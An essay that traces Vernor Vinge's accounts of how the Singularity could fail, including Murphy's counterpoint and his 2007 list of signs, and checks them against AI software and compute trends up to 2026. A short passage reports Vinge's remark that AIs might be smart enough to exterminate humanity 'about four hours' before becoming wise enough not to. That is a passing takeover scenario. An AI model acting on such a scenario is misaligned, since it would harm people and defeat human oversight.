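# Vernor Vinge's "Age of Failed Dreams": the signs that the Singularity is not coming

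## The Singularity and Vinge's earlier accounts of how it could fail, 1993–2005

The Technological Singularity is Vernor Vinge's name for the creation of beings that surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension. Vinge (1944–2024) wrote science fiction and taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University. He held that people living before the Singularity could not foresee what would come after it. *Accelerating Change 2005* (Udell, 2005) reports how he explained this to a conference audience. Mark Twain, brought forward from the mid-1800s, could understand the present day in an afternoon and would enjoy it, but nobody could explain any of it to a goldfish. Humans trying to understand the world after the Singularity, he said, would be in the goldfish's position.

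Vinge first wrote about the Singularity in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. He continued to think it likely, but he kept returning to the possibility that it would never arrive. In February 2007 he devoted a talk to that possibility, Vinge (2007), *What If the Singularity Does Not Happen*, in which he listed the signs of such a future and called its early years the Age of Failed Dreams. He had worked out most of the talk's ideas between 1993 and 2005.

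Both the forecast and the doubts start from Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Vinge used the term loosely to mean exponential growth in hardware performance. Doubling every two years multiplies performance by 1,024 in twenty years.

### The 1993 essay

Vinge (1993) made the full case in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March of that year. He named four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so close that user and machine amount to one superhuman mind, and biological improvement of the human brain. Three of the four depend largely on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, so he expected the event within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that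 AI enthusiasts had been making this sort of claim for thirty years. Vinge therefore gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge stood by these dates. In *Technological Singularity*, a reprint of the essay with comments from 2003, Vinge (2013) wrote that the range was still reasonable. The novelist Jo Walton, in *A Finite Future* (2011), quoted a then-recent interview in which he again said that, barring catastrophes such as nuclear war, he would be surprised if the Singularity had not happened by 2030.

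The essay contains two sets of symptoms. If the Singularity were coming, Vinge expected automation to replace higher and higher-level jobs until there was true technological unemployment. He also expected ideas to spread ever faster, and thought the time a radical idea took to become commonplace had already shrunk from decades to about eighteen months.

The other set, the symptoms of failure, takes up one long paragraph. It begins with a workshop that Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, held in August 1992 on how to build a machine that thinks. The participants mostly agreed that minds could run on something other than biology, but disagreed about how much computing a brain does. A minority thought the largest computers of 1992 were within three orders of magnitude of the brain. The majority thought hardware would match it in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected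 that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case the computers might be ten orders of magnitude short of the brain.

If hardware performance doubles every two years, a gap of three orders of magnitude closes in about twenty years and a gap of ten orders in about sixty-six. So even if the brain were very powerful, the Singularity would only have been delayed until the late 2050s, provided hardware kept improving. But in this future, Vinge wrote, the performance curves would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work that further progress required. Each generation of chips is harder to design than the last, so without that automation, engineers would eventually reach the limit of the complexity they could manage, and the delay would become permanent.

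Vinge thought the same would follow if either the physicist Roger Penrose or the philosopher John Searle was right about machine intelligence. Penrose had argued that human insight goes beyond anything an algorithm can do, and Searle had argued that running a program, however good, is not enough for understanding. Penrose's argument fits the scenario well, but Searle's fits it less well because a machine that understood nothing in his sense might still be an excellent chip designer.

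Vinge wrote that people in this world would have very powerful hardware, and signal processing good enough to make digital devices seem analog, but that nothing would ever wake up. They would probably see it as a golden age, and it would also be "an end of progress". He took the picture from the molecular biologist Gunther Stent, whose book *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969) predicted such a halt. Stent himself named the development of transhuman intelligence as something that would break his projections.

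### Murphy's counterpoint to Moore's Law

Five years later, Vinge had shifted his concern from hardware to software. The economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the Singularity for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998); thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. In his answer to the philosopher Max More, Vinge proposed imagining that it is 2050 and the Singularity never happened, then writing an essay on why it was obvious all along that it could not. He thought the most likely barrier was a rule he named "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Under this rule, the greatest effectiveness that software can reach is proportional to the logarithm of how effective its hardware is, counting speed, bandwidth and memory.

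With E for the best achievable effectiveness of software, H for the power of the hardware and k for a constant, this is

E = k · log H

If logarithms are to base 2 and k is 1, hardware of power 2^10 supports software of effectiveness 10. Doubling that effectiveness to 20 requires hardware of power 2^20, roughly a thousandfold improvement. The next doubling, to 40, requires 2^40, a further factor of about a million. If hardware power doubles every two years, the first step takes 20 years, the second takes 40, and the third would take 80.

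So Moore's Law can hold perfectly and software will still improve slowly. Each doubling of hardware adds the same fixed amount, k, to what software can do, so exponential growth in hardware produces only linear growth in software's abilities. The formula gives an upper limit, and real programs could do worse.

Vinge did not claim that the counterpoint was true, and he called his own wording "a bungle" because it gives "effectiveness" no quantitative meaning. This matters because if every ten points of effectiveness stand for a doubling of the useful work a program can do, the same straight line describes steady exponential growth in useful work, which is no longer bad news. Until somebody defines what E measures, the formula expresses a worry about diminishing returns and cannot be tested. Vinge expected the analysts of 2050 to come up with a better version.

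If the worry was justified, he wrote, every attempt at a very large, complex system would "go down in flames", and the Y2K problem (the fear that older programs would misread the year 2000) would be only the first famous case. But he expected some large systems to fail on the way to the Singularity too, so such failures are a weak sign that it is not coming. He preferred to watch how people build programs. If they kept treating the job as "software engineering", with deterministic methods, he would bet against the Singularity. If the most powerful systems came to rely on non-deterministic, biological approaches, it was probably coming. He answered the objection that nobody would trust a life-critical system to something as unpredictable as an animal by saying that people had done so before, and gave Lassie as his example.

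By 2003, Vinge thought his 1993 paragraph had missed the strongest argument against his own forecast: even with enough raw hardware, "we may not be able to organize the parts" so that they behave in a superhuman way. By then he was calling the counterpoint "semi-whimsical". He wanted people to watch progress with large software projects and in applying biological models to massively parallel and networked machines.

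### A Deepness in the Sky

Between the 1998 exchange and the 2003 comments, Vinge published *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), a Hugo Award-winning novel about people who live with such a limit. It takes place thousands of years after hardware and software have stopped improving. Its traders, the Qeng Ho, travel between stars at less than the speed of light and can live for about five hundred years. *So High, So Low, So Many Things to Know* (2011) notes in a review of the book that they use the name "Failed Dreams" for artificial intelligence, nanotechnology, faster-than-light travel and the other things that never worked out. Vinge had used a similar phrase in 1998, when he told Hanson's commenters that in his stories of this kind, technical progress saturates within a few hundred years and humankind looks back on the present as the "era of failed dreams".

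The traders' computers still run on a Unix core, and one of their most valued specialists is the programmer-archaeologist, who searches old code for something usable. In the account given by Groce, a software researcher at Oregon State University, a young programmer looks at the layers of code beneath the interfaces and proposes to rewrite it all. Some of those layers were written for very different situations and occasionally cause fatal accidents. His teachers tell him that he and a thousand equally good programmers would need a century, and would end up with a different mess. So the crew find a program written five hundred years earlier for a similar emergency and adapt it with minor revisions. Groce reads the book as an extreme version of "No Silver Bullet", the 1986 essay in which the computer scientist Fred Brooks argued that no single invention would make programming ten times more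 productive within a decade.

The same limit affects even menial work. In the opening chapters, which the publisher put online as *Read Two Chapters From Vernor Vinge's A Deepness in the Sky* (2023), apprentices on a starship expedition clean bacterial filters. Machines could do most of the work, but some judgement calls are beyond the best automation available.

Readers of Vinge's earlier novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) know that the dreams failed because of local physics. Walton explains in Reactor's *A Deepness in the Sky, the Tragical History of Pham Nuwen* (2008) that the galaxy of the series has Zones with different physics. Further out, machines can think better than humans and ships can travel faster than light. The traders live in the Slow Zone, where neither is possible, and they don't know that other Zones exist.

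A fictional law is not evidence of a limit in the real world, but the story does show the position of people who have only their own failures to go on. After thousands of years, the traders have concluded that AI cannot be built. They are right about their own region and wrong about the galaxy as a whole, but they can't learn this from anything they can observe from inside it.

After finishing the book in March 1999, Hanson (1999) wrote in *Re: Review of Vinge's Deepness in the Sky* that its ceiling on software complexity was plausible, and he was willing to accept the resulting lack of AI and advanced automation. He thought the same ceiling might explain why medicine stalls. The near-halt in physics seemed more arbitrary to him, and the absence of nanotechnology more puzzling. He was most puzzled that no civilisation in the book uses more than a tiny part of its solar system before it collapses.

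Hanson also calculated how long the book's civilisations last. In one scene, ships come to a meeting from 300 star systems, on voyages of 100 to 1,000 years each way, and about a third of their home civilisations will have fallen by the time they return. If the risk of collapse is constant, civilisations last an average of roughly 500 to 5,000 years after reaching the stars. He estimated that at the growth rates of the 1990s, even 500 years would typically multiply a population a thousandfold and an economy ten-billion-fold, but the book shows no such growth. He suspected that "Vinge doesn't really believe in these limits."

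The computer engineer Wei Dai replied in April. Dai (1999) thought the book's central assumption was that no stable form of social organisation is possible in the Slow Zone, or that its inhabitants cannot discover one. Societies there become more fragile as they grow richer and more advanced, so governments hold back growth and dangerous research to postpone the collapse. That would explain the slow growth and, together with the limits on complexity, the missing nanotechnology. Dai did not think Vinge himself believed the limits could be completely ruled out.

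Dai's repair works, but it adds a second limit unrelated to programming. By itself, a ceiling on software explains a world without AI or advanced automation. Vinge would probably have extended this explanation to nanotechnology, since he had agreed in 1998 that without superintelligence, nanotechnology's design problems would become so complex that progress as a whole would level off. The unused asteroids and the regular falls of civilisation need another cause.

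### The two talks of 2005

In April 2005 Vinge took the question to an audience of programmers, at the annual conference of the computing association USENIX in Anaheim, California. Nobody knows what software technology will be in twenty years, Vinge (2005), in *Possible Futures for Software*, began his abstract, and he offered four scenarios in place of a forecast. The reason for working with scenarios, Vinge (2005) explained in his notes for the talk, was that one can watch for the symptoms of each and perhaps prevent the bad ones. Three of the four came from asking what can happen to an exponential curve. It can collapse, in which case the machines stop. It can carry on for long enough to produce the Singularity. Or it can flatten, and he called that future "Legacy Software Forever". (The remaining scenario was about governments that build law enforcement into every chip.)

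Vinge thought the curve might flatten because hardware engineers ran out of inventiveness or because programmers could not manage complexity above a certain level. The symptoms would depend on the cause. He expected more and more software bloat for less and less payoff, enormous failures of software projects, and a growing stock of inventions that people could make but don't, a rule he credited to Steve Edelson. He also listed Murphy's counterpoint. These problems would eventually cause research in physics and materials science to flounder, and only then would the hardware trends level out.

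Hardware stops last in this account, so anyone looking for signs can't assume that software is healthy just because Moore's Law still holds. Some hardware could also outlast the rest, with simple, regular structures such as memory chips improving for a good while longer. Phil Hollenback, a system administrator in the audience, described the result in OSNews' *USENIX 2005 UNIX in Southern California Day Three* (2005) as a laptop much like those of 2005, with a memory card that holds everything anyone has ever written. He found that both intriguing and depressing. Vinge imagined that some programmers would be relieved to finally have time to do things right, but he thought most would be choosing between software archaeology and reinventing the wheel.

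In September he spoke at Accelerating Change, a conference on artificial intelligence and on using computers to amplify human intelligence. According to Udell, exponential curves were so common on the slides there that people joked about the exponential growth of exponential growth charts. Udell thought the field had always lacked a theory from which to build machine intelligence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, another speaker, held that this did not matter, since within a decade or two people would be able to scan a brain in enough detail to copy it by brute force. If Kurzweil was right, people could avoid the problem of software complexity, because nobody has to understand a program to copy it. Vinge's own biological methods could avoid it in a similar way. The counterpoint is most convincing for software that people have to specify and write themselves.

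For this audience, Vinge (2005) restated the counterpoint and reduced the symptoms of failure to three: large software projects fail, demand for hardware does not keep up with Moore's Law, and software is too weak to support radical hardware research. The third goes back to the blocked design automation of 1993, and the April talk had already included failing projects and floundering materials research. The new symptom, weak demand, gives the slowdown a commercial cause, since a company that knows how to build a faster chip may find too few customers with programs that need one.

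Vinge had not changed his forecast. He told the conference that the Singularity was "not at all a sure thing" but remained the most likely non-catastrophic future.

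## The 2007 talk and its list of signs

Vinge gave the talk on 15 February 2007 at the Cowell Theater in Fort Mason Center, San Francisco. The Long Now Foundation, which is building a 10,000-year clock, hosted it as part of its lecture series, Seminars About Long-term Thinking. The invitation was awkward for Vinge because, as he wrote in his notes, long-term thinking is impractical if the Singularity is coming. But if it never happens, planning more than fifty years ahead could be very useful. He therefore talked about futures without a Singularity, and assumed that nobody invents faster-than-light travel either.

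For people who came across the talk out of context, Vinge repeated his 2005 forecast that the Singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic outcome.

The exact list of signs is in those notes, which Vinge called his "slides" and posted on his university's website. They are not a transcript of the talk, and he added a remark to them a year later. The Foundation's page for the talk has a looser summary by Stewart Brand, who also questioned Vinge afterwards. Brand mentions enormous software projects that had already failed at the FBI, in air traffic control and at the IRS, the US tax agency. None of these examples is in the notes. Brand also goes from failed software to lagging hardware without mentioning the fall in demand that connects them in Vinge's version.

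### The signs in order

Vinge started from the assumption that nobody ever figures out how to "do the software" or, in more mystical terms, how to "find the soul in the hardware". He then listed "possible symptoms".

The first sign on the list is that writing software remains "the province of software engineering". Two years earlier, in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) expected software projects near the Singularity to fall into three groups. Programmers would prove some very constrained programs correct mathematically and build many others step by step from a specification. The rest would be "Mongo Projects", very large things that people badly want but cannot specify, although they are sure they will recognise success when they see it. He also expected programming to become an exercise in evolution, embryology, teaching or sociology. If the Singularity fails, these methods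 do not replace engineering, and people keep trying to write specifications for projects that cannot be specified.

The next sign is that projects that try to exploit growing hardware power fail "in more and more spectacular ways". A rich sponsor can often patch a bad system, reduce what it has to do and declare it finished, but some of these projects fail so badly that "no amount of money can disguise the failure", and their sponsors can only abandon them.

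Vinge's list has a separate entry for total automation projects, which are large systems that run without human operators. He wrote that human air traffic controllers occasionally cause a collision, but under full automation a single programming error could send twelve planes to the same spot at once. The same faulty code may be running in every sector, while a tired controller endangers only the planes in one.

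These software problems would also affect hardware. If nobody can make proper use of more advanced hardware, fewer people will buy it, and Vinge expected manufacturers to "back off in their improvement schedules". Moore's Law then fails in practice, even though engineers may see no physical barrier to better chips.

Eventually basic research in the related areas of materials science stagnates too, partly because the researchers don't get new generations of computers to work with.

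Simple and highly regular hardware, such as data storage, is the last to stall. A memory chip repeats one small pattern billions of times, so a bigger chip does not need a proportionally more complicated design. People in this world end up with extraordinarily good audio-visual entertainment, "but nothing transcendental", and with some very large databases but no software to use them properly.

The last sign on the list is the absence of strong AI, meaning a machine at least as intelligent as a human. By then, most people are not surprised. Other inventions that would need something like AI for their greatest success also fail to appear. Vinge's example is the general assembler, a hypothetical nanotechnology machine that could build almost any object molecule by molecule. He calls the early years of this period the Age of Failed Dreams.

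### How one failure leads to the next

Most of the signs on the list form a causal chain. Software proves too difficult for the people writing it, so ambitious projects fail. After these failures, customers lose interest in faster hardware, manufacturers slow its development, and researchers who depend on faster computers get less done.

The 2007 notes stop there, but in April 2005 Vinge had the last two steps in the opposite order, with research floundering before hardware levelled out. Together, the two versions form a loop in which slower hardware holds back research and weaker research makes the next generation of hardware harder to build. This loop could make a temporary slump permanent. If somebody wrote a wonderful program after ten years of weak demand, customers would want faster chips again, but the materials for those chips might not exist.

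The table sorts the signs by their place in the chain and by how things stood when Vinge gave the talk.

| Sign | Place in the chain | In 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Software stays with software engineering | Background cause | Already true |
| Projects that exploit new hardware fail more spectacularly | Cause of weak demand | Large failures already familiar |
| Some projects fail too deeply for money to hide | Cause of weak demand | Already familiar |
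| Total automation projects fail | Cause of weak demand | A hypothetical case in the notes |
| Hardware demand falls and Moore's Law stops | Consequence, and cause of the research slump | Not happening |
| Materials research stagnates | Consequence, which feeds back into hardware | Not happening |
| Storage and other regular hardware stall last | Late consequence | Still improving |
| No strong AI or general assemblers | The outcome itself | Already true |

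Much of the list describes the conditions of 2007 continuing into the future. Several of the signs, including the absence of strong AI, were already present when Vinge gave the talk. The absence of strong AI can't serve as an early warning, since it is what the other signs are meant to predict.

The step from failed projects to weak demand seems the most doubtful. Some programs can use almost any amount of extra computing without new ideas about software. If meteorologists halve a weather model's grid spacing in all three dimensions and also halve its time step, the same model needs sixteen times as much computation. Film studios and game players can also use a lot more hardware, which is consistent with Vinge's own prediction of superb entertainment. For demand to fall as he described, customers like these would have to be too few, or too easily satisfied, to pay for the next generation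 of chips.

### How much a sign can show

Vinge gave no thresholds for his signs, such as how many projects have to fail or how far demand has to drop. "More and more spectacular" is a particularly hard test to apply, because projects grow. If the failure rate stays at one project in ten while the typical budget rises tenfold, the failures become ten times as expensive even though programmers are no worse at their jobs.

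Vinge set no deadline either. The closest he came was a joke about 2040 (2045 in a reprint), when nerds in old-folks homes wander around asking, "But ... but, where's the Singularity?" His own forecast was that the Singularity would arrive by 2030, at least ten years before the scene in the joke.

It also matters how often each sign would turn up in a world where the Singularity is on its way. Bayes' theorem makes this exact. Write F for "the Singularity fails" and S for "the sign appears". Then

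P(F | S) = P(S | F) × P(F) / [P(S | F) × P(F) + P(S | not F) × P(not F)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that somebody starts with a 30% probability that the Singularity fails. Large software projects go wrong in almost any future, so let the probability of seeing spectacular project failures be 0.95 if the Singularity fails and 0.80 if it doesn't. Seeing them raises the 30% only to 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.560), or about 34%.

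A collapse in hardware demand with no physical cause might have a probability of 0.60 if the Singularity fails and 0.05 if it doesn't. Seeing such a collapse would then put the probability of failure at 0.180 / (0.180 + 0.035), or about 84%. If the Singularity fails, this sign is less likely than project failures, but it is much better evidence because it would be so rare otherwise. The 0.05 applies only if the observer has ruled out a recession, a war or anything else that might stop people from buying computers.

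Three of Vinge's signs are about failing projects, so it is easy to count one failure more than once. A disastrous air traffic control system could qualify as a spectacular failure, a project that money couldn't save and a failure of total automation. With the invented numbers, someone who treated it as three independent pieces of evidence would go from 30% to about 42%, when the disaster justifies only 34%.

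Missing signs are evidence too, but the ranking changes. If spectacular project failures stopped altogether, the estimate would fall from 30% to about 10%. If hardware demand never collapsed, it would fall to about 15%. So a sign that is weak evidence when it appears can be quite informative when it doesn't. A collapse in hardware demand would come late in the chain, so healthy demand in the early years doesn't rule it out. Vinge gave no timetable, so nobody can say when the absence of a collapse should start to count in full.

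### What Vinge thought would follow

Some consequences of a failed Singularity might seem comforting. One concerns Edelson's Law, which in the 2007 wording holds that the number of important insights "that are not being made" grows exponentially with time. Vinge blamed this on technological progress moving too fast for "merely human minds" to keep up. If the insights within reach double every decade and people can make only a fixed number of them, the backlog soon doubles about every decade too. Slower progress would give people a chance to catch up, although he suspected that bioscience databases would still fill faster than anyone could analyse them. He also suggested, sarcastically, that programmers might even find time to redo a century of "really crummy software" in a clean and rational way.

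He was less optimistic about survival. Environmental and military threats would remain. He thought fear of nuclear terrorism had distracted people from what he called the narrow passage of 1970–1990, when tens of thousands of nuclear weapons might have gone off within days.

Vinge drew three scenarios for the longer term as curves on a graph of technological power against population, with no time axis. According to Brand, the curve starts at the 0.3 kilowatts of a human body, with fewer than 100,000 people. It passes the one-megawatt steam engine at a population of one billion and reaches the 13-gigawatt power plants of the present. In "A Return to MADness" (after mutually assured destruction), environmental stress drives nations back to nuclear confrontation. One "bad afternoon" sends the survivors back to the Stone Age, and they gradually die out. In "The Golden Age", population settles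 peacefully at around three billion, and people use education, communication and longer lives to build a stable civilisation. Vinge compared this to Stent's vision of the end of progress.

"The Wheel of Time" is a series of disasters and recoveries, in which archaeologists and "software dumpster divers" matter most because they can recover lost tools. Brand reports that Vinge thought it the most probable of the three scenarios. In the notes, Vinge claimed only that it was much more plausible than The Golden Age.

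His remedy was self-sufficient settlements in space. Humanity has only one history to learn from, so it can't tell which risks are deadly. Vinge compared this to someone trying to judge a diet from their own life, without anything like the Framingham study, which has followed the health of a Massachusetts town's residents for decades. Separate settlements would be separate experiments, and they could exchange results by radio. Launching a kilogram to low Earth orbit then cost $5,000 to $10,000, and he wanted that to fall at least tenfold before anyone began another major programme of human spaceflight.

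### The opposite list, June 2008

Sixteen months after the talk, Vinge published *Signs of the singularity* (Vinge, 2008), which discussed evidence that the Singularity is coming. It closed an issue of the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. The opening article, *The Singularity* (Zorpette and Horgan, 2008), had compared the idea to the religious Rapture. Vinge stood by his 2030 prediction and described five paths to the Singularity, which might combine. Four came from his 1993 essay. The fifth, "Digital Gaia", was a network of microprocessors in everyday objects that becomes effective enough to count as a superhuman being.

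Vinge conceded that using trends for outright forecasting "is asking for embarrassment", but he thought some trends at least made the Singularity possible. One was the improvement of hardware, for which he expected demand to continue "as long as the software people can successfully exploit Moore's Law". He also recalled that in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated the brain's raw computing power and projected that hardware for roughly human-level performance would be available by 2010. If Moravec was right and there was still no strong AI well after 2010, the software would be to blame.

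Vinge also suggested watching a shoreline, a metaphor he took from Robin Hanson, whose article *Economics Of The Singularity* appeared in the same issue of IEEE Spectrum. Tasks that humans do best are dry land, tasks that machines do best are ocean, and the water rises as machines get cheaper or smarter. Vinge wrote that a continent of human-only tasks had shrunk to an archipelago by the end of the 1900s, and he proposed asking whether any place on it was "safe from further inundation". This is easier to check than most of the 2007 list, since anyone can name a task and see whether a machine now does it.

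Slow automation doesn't prove that the Singularity is far off, however. Hanson pointed out that the land may include a wide plateau, a large number of jobs that machines can almost do. A small further rise in the water would then flood the whole plateau, and machines could do all of those jobs at once. He also argued that machines had so far displaced relatively few workers and had mostly raised the incomes of the others, because when machines do their tasks better, the remaining human tasks become more valuable. Wages can therefore rise even as machines become able to do more jobs.

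Vinge thought the end might come even faster than that. In a passage that Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quoted, he imagined a research group trying variations on a general theory until one experiment "finally gets things right" and transforms the world within hours. He based this partly on how fast malicious code spreads and on how much faster early humans could change things than other animals. After the 2007 talk, Brand had asked him how long AIs would be smart enough to exterminate humanity but not yet wise enough to keep it around, and Vinge had answered, "About four hours."

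Such a sudden transition makes some of the failure signs hard to interpret. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, had described it as taking perhaps less than 100 hours, "without obvious precursors". A week beforehand, the world might still have no strong AI, programmers doing software engineering, and large projects failing, just as in the Age of Failed Dreams. The hardware in the two futures should differ well before the transition, because Vinge's route to superhuman AI needs powerful computers, and manufacturers will keep improving them only if people keep buying them.

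By July 2010, Vinge's friends were asking whether the Singularity was on schedule. Vinge (2010) replied that he still stood by his forecast and the dates he had given in 1993.

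## What has happened to the signs about software

### How people make software

When Vinge reaffirmed his dates in July 2010, the first sign on his 2007 list was fully present. People made nearly all software by specifying it, writing it line by line and testing it. In April 2005 Vinge had named "the end of software engineering" as a feature of the years just before the Singularity. A change of that kind began in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest with a neural network. The right label was missing from the network's five best guesses for about 15% of the pictures, compared with 26% for the runner-up.

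A neural network is a long calculation full of adjustable numbers, its weights. In training, a computer runs examples through the network, measures the error L, and moves each weight w slightly in the direction that reduces it:

w → w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. After enough steps the network can recognise a cat, although nobody has written a rule for doing so. In 2017 Andrej Karpathy, who then ran AI at Tesla, named this approach "Software 2.0". People choose the goal and collect the examples, and training produces the program.

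This is close to what Vinge meant by programming as training. He also correctly predicted "resource abuse" that would make the most wasteful programmers of 2005 "look like Scrooge". The computation used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Trained models then began to write ordinary code as well. GitHub Copilot, which suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed, came out in June 2022. Later tools, called agents, take on a whole task and submit a pull request, a proposed change that somebody normally reviews before it becomes part of the program. Agents drafted 17% of the pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub in March 2026 and more than 40% in September, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Google said in April that AI generated 75% of its new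 code, which engineers then approved, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Ghosh (2026), in *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic*, reported in June that Claude writes more than 80% of new production code at Anthropic, the company that makes it.

Shares like these don't show how much more software people get. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the share that developers later reversed did not rise. When the researchers compared developers only with colleagues in the same month, they attributed a 1.46-fold increase to AI. They treat this lower figure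 as their main estimate.

As the company sped up, the share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but only by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. That fits Vinge's worry about legacy software, although the newer repositories also use more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference.

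In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured both code changes and software releases by more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. With every kind of AI tool in use, developers recorded 180% more code changes, but they worked on 50% more projects and made only 30% more releases of finished software. More new apps appeared in the big app stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise.

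Their explanation is that AI output and human effort are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. The effect is easy to see in a single stage of production. With equal weights on AI output A and human effort P (chosen here only for illustration), that elasticity gives

Y = (½ · A⁻³ + ½ · P⁻³)^(−1/3)

If A and P both start at 1, Y is 1. If A then grows without limit while P stays the same, Y never rises above 1.26. People still have to decide what to build, check it and release it, and unlimited code helps little with that. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found the same bottleneck across 718 firms. After those firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision.

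The first sign has clearly reversed for the AI models themselves. A general-purpose assistant is a good example of what Vinge called a Mongo Project, since nobody can write a full specification for it, and companies build it mainly by training. Whether the sign has reversed for ordinary code is less clear. An agent that writes a program, tests it and submits it for review is following the methods of software engineering, and people still specify the work and answer for the product. But much of the engineering can now be done without a human engineer. At the company that He and colleagues studied, nearly a third of pull requests ended up with no human review.

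### Whether software lags behind hardware

Vinge's larger worry was that software would fail to make use of better hardware. In some fields, software had kept up reasonably well even before his talk. In 2013 the researcher Katja Grace compared the gains from better algorithms and better hardware in chess, Go, physics simulations and several other problems. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) summarizes her results as showing that, over several decades, algorithms contributed 50 to 100% as much as hardware. Grace regarded the figures as optimistic, because people tend to measure progress where it is fast.

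In AI, software has since improved faster than hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives estimates that the computation a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year, and that algorithmic progress, the gain in what a system can do with the same computation, is about threefold a year. Over five years, the first rate compounds to less than fourfold and the second to about 243-fold.

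Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave a central estimate of sixfold improvement a year, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. The range is wide because they had only three families of models from which to estimate how much extra computation helps. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, had access to the company's internal figures. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He still thought computation was perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

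Software and hardware progress are hard to separate, though. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements do little on small training runs and a lot on large ones. In his made-up example, one technique cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 for a training run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 for one of 10²⁵. Some apparent software progress would therefore have been worth very little without bigger machines. This still counts against Vinge's failure scenario, in which nobody can make proper use of the bigger machines.

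The same data offer a way to test Murphy's counterpoint, his conjecture that the best achievable software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. Ho and colleagues combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score C. On this scale OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 1.60 and its GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then related the score to F, the number of operations used in training:

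C = k · ln F + b

The term b represents the quality of the algorithms. If b is held fixed, the equation has the same form as Vinge's formula. The paper's average for k is 0.168, so ten times as much computation adds 0.39 to the score, whatever the starting amount. On this measure, Vinge seems to have been right about diminishing returns.

But the paper also relates the score to T, the time a human would need for the longest tasks a model can usually complete:

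T = exp(3.69 · C − 4.58)

Substituting the first equation into the second makes T proportional to F^0.62, so ten times the computation now lets a model do tasks about 4.2 times as long (2.8 or 5.5 times with the lowest and highest of the three estimates of k). Returns still diminish, but exponential growth in hardware now produces exponential growth in what the software can do. If computation grows fivefold a year, hardware alone would make the tasks about 2.7 times as long each year, and better algorithms alone would make them about three times as long. Both equations are rough fits, but the two factors multiply to about 8, close to the 7.6 a year that Ho and colleagues' overall trend implies.

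So the counterpoint holds if effectiveness means the capability score, but not if it means the length of a job that somebody can hand over. Vinge admitted in 1998 that his wording left effectiveness undefined. Task length seems closer to what he cared about, because the failed projects he described were large jobs that nobody could finish.

The data can't refute the counterpoint as a claim about the best *possible* software, because nobody knows how much further the algorithm term b can rise. It has been rising by about 0.3 a year, so the programs of a few years ago were well short of whatever the limit is.

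Even a strictly logarithmic law would not rule out the Singularity. As long as hardware keeps improving exponentially, effectiveness rises steadily and eventually passes any fixed level, including the human one. A steady rise can also look sudden on a single benchmark. In Ho and colleagues' model, a benchmark score follows an S-shaped curve as capability passes the difficulty of the test. If the curve has a slope of 4, a model one unit below the difficulty scores 2% and a model one unit above it scores 98%. At the 0.55 units a year they measured for the best models, the rise from 2% to 98% takes less than four years.

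Progress has also accelerated. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on a similar index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined how badly OpenAI's models predict held-out text from the company's codebase before they are trained to be assistants. This error, on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. The faster stretch covers only some months of 2026, so it may not last, but progress would have slowed if the field had run into a software ceiling.

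### Failed projects

Large projects have kept failing. Brand's summary of the 2007 talk named the FBI and air traffic control, and both cases were over by then. The FBI spent about $170 million on the Virtual Case File, meant to replace its paper case records, and abandoned it in 2005. The Justice Department's inspector general blamed much of the failure on requirements that the bureau had never properly settled and on frequent changes of management. The FBI had also planned to move everyone to the new system at once, with no way back if it didn't work.

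The Federal Aviation Administration's Advanced Automation System, a larger project, was supposed to replace the computers and workstations of US air traffic controllers. Its estimated cost rose from $2.5 billion to about $7 billion before the agency cancelled major parts of it in 1994. About $1.5 billion of the $2.6 billion already spent was wasted. Again the customer kept changing the requirements, one of which was that the system be down for no more than about three seconds a year.

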